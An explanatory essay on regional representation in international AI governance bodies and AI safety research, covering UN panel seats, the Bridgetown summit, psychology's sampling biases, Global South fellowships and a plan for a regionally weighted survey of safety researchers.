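Relative to population, Europe has about three times its share of the panel's seats, Africa has roughly its share, and Asia has only half, largely because of the limit of two members per nationality. China and India have 35% of the world's people but could have filled at most four of the 40 seats. Together they have three, and Saint Kitts and Nevis, with about 50,000 people, has one.

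The result for Africa changes if the benchmark is the General Assembly, where every country has one vote. African countries make up 54 of its 193 members (28%), so Africa's eight seats are too few by that standard.

The members serve in a personal capacity, and they do not always work in their country of nationality. Ethiopia's member leads a Microsoft laboratory in Kenya. Nigeria's member, Rita Orji, is a professor in Canada, so counting seats by employer location would move hers from Africa to North America. The panel elected Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa of the Philippines as its co-chairs. Media Rights Agenda's *UN Scientific Panel Warns AI Benefits Will Depend on Governance* describes Ressa as a dual citizen of the Philippines and the United States.

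The panel released a preliminary report on July 1, 2026. Mila, the Montreal research institute that Bengio founded, says several people in its community helped produce it. Bengio also chairs the International AI Safety Report, so agreement between the two reports is weaker evidence than agreement between unconnected groups would be. When the Assembly appointed the panel, the British representative urged its members to publish their procedures for writing reports and handling disagreements. A list of who drafted each chapter would also help.

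The concerns the panel has taken up are easier to see. In statements the UN published about the report, Bengio warned that science can't currently guarantee that AI won't cause catastrophic harm, and Ressa said the world won't get the benefits AI promises if it stays on its present course. China had asked the panel to treat capacity-building as a core issue, and the panel published a brief on it in November. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) reports that the brief recommends that countries test AI systems in their own languages. China's request may not have prompted the brief, since the Secretary-General, António Guterres, also wanted more money for capacity-building.

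### A seat for every country

The same UN resolution created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva on July 6 and 7, 2026. The Dialogue is open to every UN member, and its co-chairs came from El Salvador and Estonia. Guterres later said that 111 of the participating countries had never joined a discussion on AI, by which he presumably meant international talks. According to IISD, he gave the Dialogue four priorities: safety, red lines, capacity and transparency.

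If formal membership were enough, the Dialogue should have satisfied most critics. Three days before it opened, two civil-society coalitions explained why it didn't satisfy them. APC's *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum* and the Global South Alliance argues that the "emerging AI order lacks legitimacy", because a few American and Chinese companies control over 90% of the world's AI data-center capacity. People in the South supply labor, minerals, land and water for these companies but have no say in what they build. The coalitions asked the Dialogue to:

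- End what they call AI extractivism.
- Apply a principle from climate treaties, that all countries share responsibility but some owe more than others.
- Hold companies accountable throughout the AI supply chain.
- Design rules for data that are fair to all countries.
- Invest in computing power as a global public resource.

The last of these fits easily under Guterres's heading of capacity. The Dialogue is less able to meet the demand for corporate accountability, because it can't regulate or enforce anything. A seat there gives a government no power over a company based in another country.

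*The Global Majority in International AI Governance* focuses on what a country needs to use its seat. It defines the Global Majority as countries in Africa, Asia, the Caribbean, Latin America and Oceania that have experienced economic marginalization and whose communities have been treated as racial minorities. Only 27% of people in low-income countries use the internet, and many Global Majority countries have too few specialists, in part because AI researchers often move abroad. A delegate without technical staff can attend every meeting and still have trouble proposing an alternative to someone else's draft. The chapter calls for meaningful participation, a redistribution of resources, and more government investment in research and policy skills.

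The chapter also points out that rules can spread to countries that had no part in writing them. Companies set standards through their products, and other governments copy the European Union's laws. Bills in Argentina, Chile and Mexico, for example, resemble the EU's AI Act. Legislators there may have copied it simply because they liked the European approach, not because they were pressured. Either way, a count of seats in international bodies can miss some of the most influential texts.

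### Whose proposals came out of Bridgetown

On November 23, 2026, the UN and Barbados held a Special Summit on AI Safety in Bridgetown. Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) gave an expected attendance of about 150. 谭's news report *古特雷斯呼吁建立人工智能风险管理多边框架* (2026) puts actual attendance at more than 250, including people from governments, companies, safety institutes, universities and civil society. The organizers planned no negotiated agreement, so the proposals that emerged are more informative than the attendance figures.

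According to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026), Guterres called on countries to begin talks on a shared framework for managing AI risks and to develop it within a year. The framework would cover testing, transparency and independent oversight of advanced models, with help for countries that can't do these things alone. The UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, described it as neither a treaty nor regulation. He also cited World Bank figures that show why some countries need help. High-income countries have 500 teams for responding to cyber incidents and similar emergencies, while low-income countries have six.

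European proposals gained support at the summit in Bridgetown. Finland and Norway had issued a call for control of frontier models, and 32 states and the European Commission signed it. Summit participants urged support for an international initiative to keep such models under human control. Finland's minister said the summit had heeded the call, according to Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety*.

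The summit's Call to Action also reflects requests from developing countries. It asks governments, companies, banks and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South. Participants also proposed that countries in a region share a pool of GPUs, the chips that run AI models.

The host's demands have made less progress. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, said small states often have no chance to comment on rules that affect them. She agreed that an AI company should pay if one of its agents hacked a Barbadian bank, and that a government should be able to cut off a company's models in an emergency. Neither idea is in allAfrica's list of what the framework would include. Negotiators could still take up both in the talks, which haven't started.

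### How far expertise justifies a small network

Defenders of the institute network can reply that testing a frontier model takes specialists, computing power and the developer's cooperation, and that few countries have all three. AISI argues that results become easier to compare when institutes with "leading expertise" agree on methods. IAPS's *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* suggests that the network offer technical knowledge and speed while UN forums provide inclusiveness and legitimacy.

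It makes sense for a few institutes to run the most demanding tests, because giving 193 governments access to an unreleased model would create a serious security risk, and most of them would learn little from it.

Diplomacy probably explains the network's membership better than expertise does. China builds frontier models, and Tsinghua University has more top-cited AI safety articles than any other organization in the Emerging Technology Observatory's count. Yet China isn't a member, while Kenya is, despite having far less frontier development and top-cited safety research.

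China has founded the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. The Week's *The geopolitics of AI* (2026) counts 29 participating countries, nearly three times the network's membership. India has joined neither. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tabassi, Renda and Wyckoff, 2026) describes China's ambition to build an alternative set of institutions. If China succeeds, each group could end up with its own tests, and a country outside both groups would have no part in designing them.

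The expertise argument is also weaker for systems already in use. Eticas audited Robot Laura, a program that warns Brazilian hospitals when a patient is likely to deteriorate, using 2,874 records from one hospital and interviews with developers and staff. Among patients aged 18 to 39, the program's warnings were right for 68% of the men and 39% of the women. The audit required records from the program's developer but no access to a frontier model.

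A country can choose what to test for even if it can't run the test itself. Barbados may be unable to measure how well a model can hack, but it can ask the institutes to find out whether the model could break into the kind of systems its banks use. The network could accept such requests from non-members and send back the results without giving anyone else access to the model.

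## Widening samples and judging whether it worked

Researchers can respond to a narrow sample in many ways, from adding a sentence about where participants live to paying for research jobs in Nairobi or Manila. The cheapest remedies only help readers see how narrow a sample is, while more expensive ones can change who takes part. Even then, researchers can easily add people from new countries without learning much from them. Psychologists have been trying such remedies for more than a decade, with modest results.

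### Psychology's record since 2010

Martingano, Trivedi-Bateman and Gauger (2026) examined 1,217 articles that six leading psychology journals published in 2024, and found that 59% of the samples were American. In earlier counts, the share was 68% for 2003 to 2007 and 62% for 2014 to 2018. If the three counts are comparable, the American share of samples has fallen by nine points in about two decades. At that rate, it would take more than a century to fall to the American share of the world's population.

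Criticism may have caused some of this fall, but a related decline began earlier. *The Neglected 95% Revisited* (Thalmayer, Toscanelli and Arnett, 2020) reports that 81% of first authors in six journals worked at American universities in 1988. The share fell to 73% in 2003 to 2007, before anyone had coined the term WEIRD, and to about 62% in 2018. The decline sped up from roughly half a percentage point a year to nearly a full point. Criticism could explain the faster decline, but so could the growth of European research.

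In 2008 Arnett suggested that journals recruit editors from other countries and let them run special issues. Ten years later, Americans still held 82% of the seats on the six editorial boards, and none of the journals had run such an issue. *Child Development*, a journal outside the six, had published a special section of international research, but in 2018 its share of American authors was about the same as that of a similar journal that had made less effort. One comparison can't prove much, but it suggests that an occasional special issue isn't enough.

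Researchers publishing in the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology* mostly replaced one convenient group, students, with another. Students fell from 67% to 39% of American samples, but 43% of them now came from Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Its workers tend to be younger, better educated and less religious than the general population.

Wider sampling is possible. *Go WILD, Not WEIRD* compares six leading psychology journals with four journals on the cognitive science of religion. About 92% of the psychology studies came from Europe and English-speaking countries, while 67% of the religion studies came from a similar group of countries. Africa supplied 7% of the religion studies and less than 1% of the psychology studies. Researchers who study religion have an obvious reason to look abroad because religions differ so much, but someone testing whether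 an AI system's explanations are clear may not see a reason to.

### Reporting countries and limiting claims

Septiandri and colleagues want FAccT to require papers to report where their participants live, which takes one sentence. Without this information, nobody can tell whether efforts to widen samples have worked, though reporting it doesn't itself widen them.

Petrutiu, Birney and colleagues (2026), in *WEIRD but Also Inconsistent*, coded 1,293 samples from five British psychology journals between 2021 and 2023. The *British Journal of Psychology* looked the least Western, with 58% of its samples from the West, but it gave no country for another 26%. Among samples with a reported country, its Western share was 78%, in the middle of the five. A journal could therefore appear to become more diverse just by reporting the country for fewer of its samples.

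Reporting only a sample's country is not enough, because a sample from Kenya could consist entirely of graduates in Nairobi. In the British journals, researchers reported gender for 95% of samples, but education for only 53% and socioeconomic status for 27%. Petrutiu and colleagues recommend reporting at least age, gender, nationality, ethnicity, socioeconomic status and education. The same reporting form won't work everywhere, since France, for example, bans collecting data on ethnicity. In *Tools of the Trade*, Singh, Barokova and colleagues (2025) offer researchers, reviewers and editors a guide to such reporting.

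A reporting rule can also fail if researchers treat it as a formality. Martingano and colleagues found that demographic reporting had improved substantially since 2014. Researchers almost always justified their choice of sample, as the American Psychological Association's standards call for, but were much less likely to analyze its diversity, which takes more work.

Limiting a paper's claims to the people studied is almost as easy. Researchers can write "German users" instead of "users" in a title. This avoids misleading readers, but they still learn nothing about users elsewhere. The likely failure is that researchers will add a standard sentence about limitations near the end of a paper but keep a title that refers to everyone. Repeating Peters and Carman's check of explainable-AI papers would show whether this was happening. If researchers had become more careful, the share of papers with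 overly broad claims should be well below the 70% that Peters and Carman found.

### Quotas and translation

A regional quota reserves part of a sample for people from each region. It sets how many people come from each region but not which people, and it makes recruitment slower and more expensive. Recruiters will often fill the quota with the people who are easiest to reach online. Petrutiu and colleagues cite research finding that people with more schooling in less WEIRD countries are culturally closer to Americans. A quota filled with such people could make a sample look global while adding few new views.

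Researchers can check whether new participants are representative of their countries by comparing their education, first language and place of residence with national statistics. The comparison matters less in a survey of AI researchers, who are highly educated everywhere.

Translation lets people take part who couldn't do so in English or who would misread some of the questions, but it also carries the original questions' assumptions into the new language. Thalmayer and colleagues explain that an imported questionnaire allows direct comparisons between countries but teaches researchers little else about the new place. A questionnaire that local researchers write from scratch has the opposite problem, because its results are hard to compare with anyone else's. Thalmayer and colleagues recommend combining the two.

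Even a careful translation can change a question's meaning. Chinese and Spanish each have one common word that covers both safety and security, so a respondent in Beijing or Bogotá might take a question about "AI safety" to include hacking. Differences in answers between languages could therefore come from the wording rather than the respondents' views. Researchers would catch many such problems by asking a few people in each language to explain the questions in their own words.

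### Does diverse authorship widen samples?

A local co-investigator could catch these problems early and would know whom to recruit. This is one reason for the common advice to diversify authorship.

Septiandri and colleagues tested a version of that advice. For each paper, they counted the countries where its authors worked and correlated this number with how educated, industrialized, rich and democratic the participants' countries were. A negative correlation means that teams spread over more countries tended to study people in less WEIRD places.

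| | FAccT (128 papers) | 95% interval | CHI (1,076 papers) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Educated | −0.06 | −0.24 to 0.10 | −0.22 | −0.30 to −0.14 |
| Industrialized | −0.07 | −0.25 to 0.10 | −0.21 | −0.29 to −0.14 |
| Rich | −0.06 | −0.25 to 0.10 | −0.23 | −0.30 to −0.16 |
| Democratic | 0.03 | −0.13 to 0.20 | −0.10 | −0.17 to −0.03 |

The link at CHI is real but weak. Even for the strongest correlation, the number of author countries statistically accounts for only about 5% of the variation in how rich the participants' countries were. At FAccT, none of the correlations differs significantly from zero.

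These results don't show that diverse authorship helps at CHI but not at FAccT, because every FAccT interval also contains the matching CHI figure. The margin of error for a weak correlation is about 2 ÷ √(number of papers), which is 0.06 for CHI and 0.18 for FAccT. With FAccT's 128 papers, a study would miss a true correlation of −0.21 about a third of the time and one of −0.10 about four times in five.

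FAccT is also a poor place to run the test because most of the papers used only existing datasets, and adding a co-author in Kenya, for example, can't change who answered an American government survey in 1994. Only 38 of the papers had collected any data of their own, and it would take about 200 such papers to have a good chance of detecting a correlation of −0.2.

The CHI result doesn't show that co-authors from more countries cause wider samples, because researchers who already plan a study in Kenya may invite a Kenyan colleague to join. The measure also doesn't account for which countries are involved, so a team from the United States, Britain and Canada scores higher than one from Kenya and India. In a second test, Septiandri and colleagues compared CHI papers by authors in one country with papers by authors in several. They report a significant difference for education, but in their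 table the difference falls just inside the range they would expect from chance.

A better test would be limited to papers with new data and would measure whether adding an author from a particular country made a study more likely to include participants from that country. It should also record when the author joined, because someone who joins after the questionnaire is final can recruit participants but can't change the questions.

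### Training researchers outside the usual cities

The most expensive remedy is to pay people to do AI safety research outside the established centers. AI Safety South Africa ran a three-month fellowship in Cape Town in early 2026. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close*, about one in 100 applicants got in. The 10 fellows came from South Africa, Sudan and six countries outside Africa. They produced research posters and, in one case, a tool for testing whether AI agents can represent people's views in a debate.

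*Fund a Fellow for the Cooperative AI Research Fellowship*, an appeal on the crowdfunding site Manifund, put the cost at about $20,500 per fellow. At MATS, the stipend and computing budget alone come to $39,000 over three months. Cape Town is also an option for researchers who can't easily get American or British visas.

Programs in Asia have been small too. In 2024, WhiteBox Research accepted 13 of 53 applicants to a part-time interpretability fellowship in Manila. Four of its fellows won third place in a research contest on testing AI systems, and another was on the team that won a separate contest. In India, Axiom Futures began a two-month fellowship in June 2024 with mentors from leading safety laboratories. No Latin American program appears to have published comparable results.

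These programs change who does the research more than they change its topics. The Cape Town organizers wanted to help shape an African research agenda, but most of the topics followed the Cooperative AI Foundation's objectives, and none of the eight named mentors is listed at an African institution. In Manila, six fellows worked on problems from a list by the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda. Following an existing agenda is reasonable for beginners, who need mentors and solvable problems, but it makes a distinctive local agenda less likely.

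ILINA, an African research program, comes closer to a local agenda. African policymaking is one of the seven areas in its governance fellowship, and suitable projects include collecting data on AI's effects in African countries. But the stated aim is to guide policymakers to govern AI in line with safety objectives, so part of the agenda is set before the research starts.

#### Do graduates stay?

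Nobody can say yet whether most graduates stay in their region. *Where do AI safety fellows go* estimates that about 80% of former fellows from nine major programs still work in AI safety, but doesn't give their locations. MATS surveyed its alumni in 2025 and grouped them by type of employer, not by country.

The programs aim both to build local safety communities and to help people join organizations elsewhere. WhiteBox wants to build a safety community in Southeast Asia, but it also considers it a success when a fellow is accepted by an outside program such as MATS. Impact Academy's *Launching Applications for the Global AI Safety Fellowship* describes full-time, in-person placements at leading organizations, open to people from anywhere in the world. Accepting one will often mean moving.

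A South African training camp in November 2024 had mixed results. According to a report on Manifund, a third of its 24 participants applied for entry-level positions, including Anthropic's fellowship, and two reached the later stages. Six participants, possibly including some of those applicants, started the first AI safety groups at two South African universities. The number worried about funding rose from 5 to 10 during the camp, perhaps because they had learned how few paid jobs there were. Funding is also uncertain for programs. Two weeks before WhiteBox's first fellowship ended, its co-founder Brian Tan wrote that it still had no funding for a second.

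A region doesn't always lose out when people leave. *From Brain Drain to Brain Regain* (Velasco, Levels and colleagues, 2026) uses "brain circulation" for a pattern in which countries can also benefit from talent that moves. ILINA's coordinator, for instance, studied law in Nairobi and at Harvard and is now a doctoral student at Cambridge, according to LawAI's *Cecil Abungu*.

Programs could settle the question by reporting, two years later, how many graduates work on AI safety in their home region, how many do so elsewhere and how many have left the field. They should pool their figures, because small cohorts give imprecise estimates. If six of ten graduates stayed, the true rate for similar people could be anywhere from about 26% to 88%. Local jobs would probably do more to keep people than another short course. The University of Cape Town's *About the Hub* describes plans for honours courses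 in AI safety, which would need teachers.

### Adding people for show

Auditors should want to discourage token samples, which add a country to a study but can teach researchers nothing. Counting each country once per article rewards these samples. An article with six American experiments and one in Brazil, for example, would count as half American. When Thalmayer and colleagues counted every sample instead, the American share in the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology* rose from 60% to 74%.

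Participation can be meaningful even when the sample is small. Eight interviews in Nairobi may reveal a harm that nobody in London had thought of. The interviews become token if the researchers cite them as proof that the project reflects African views, or if nothing the eight people said could have changed the project. Bo and colleagues call adding participants for appearances "human-washing".

A team can guard against this by writing down, before recruiting, what it would change if the new participants disagreed with the old ones. A company that asks people in Lagos to review a chatbot's rules a week before launch may find that it would change nothing. Reviewers could later ask for a list of the participants' suggestions and what the team did with each.

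Strict rules could make the problem worse. If a conference required every paper to include participants from three continents, researchers with a purely technical result would have to recruit people they didn't need. The rule would also do little for the theory-testing experiments that Sherman defends.

### A plan for surveying 300 safety researchers

Suppose a team wants to know which problems AI safety researchers think deserve more work. Its benchmark is everyone who has published on AI safety in the past three years, under ETO's broad definition, grouped by their employer's country. The population shares below are hypothetical. A real team would estimate them from publication records, leaving out articles with no known country.

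| Region | Share of the field | Proportional sample | Target | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States and Canada | 30% | 90 | 65 | ±12 points |
| Europe and Oceania | 28% | 84 | 60 | ±13 points |
| China | 17% | 51 | 45 | ±15 points |
| Rest of Asia | 18% | 54 | 50 | ±14 points |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 4% | 12 | 40 | ±15 points |
| Africa | 3% | 9 | 40 | ±15 points |

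A proportional sample would include only nine people in Africa, with a margin of error of about 33 points. The plan therefore sets a minimum of 40 people per region and reweights the answers when calculating totals. This reduces the effective sample size to about 247, so the margin for the whole field rises only slightly, from 5.7 points to 6.2.

The team should invite a random selection of researchers from each region, because an open link would favor people who are already well connected. About 22% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted in 2016 responded. At that rate, getting 40 responses would take about 186 invitations. No more than ten of a region's 40 respondents should work at the same institution, or a single department in Cape Town could supply most of the responses for Africa.

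The questionnaire would be available in English, Chinese, French, Spanish and Portuguese. Most people who publish on AI can read English, but some may be more willing to answer a long survey in their own language. Two people would translate each version separately and compare the results. About five researchers per language would then explain what they think each question means.

A co-investigator in each region would join before the team writes the questions. Respondents would name the most neglected problem in their own words before seeing a list to rank. If they saw the list first, it would be hard to find out what was missing from it.

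The team should publish:

- The number of people invited and the number who responded, by region and language.
- Results for each region, and totals with and without weights.
- Respondents' countries of work and education, and how many trained in North America or Europe.
- The questions that each co-investigator proposed, and which ones the team used.
- Anonymous answers, with small countries grouped so that nobody is identifiable.

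The team should also decide in advance what would count as failure. If fewer than 30 people in a region respond, the margin of error for that region exceeds 17 percentage points, and the team should describe their answers without claiming that they represent the region. If nearly all the African respondents trained in Europe or North America, the team should check the invitation list to see whether that is true of the region's researchers or only of those who replied.

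Even if everything goes well, the survey can detect only large regional differences. The gap between Africa and North America would need to be about 20 points to stand out from chance. Measuring such gaps to within 10 points would take about 192 people in each region, or more than 1,150 in total.
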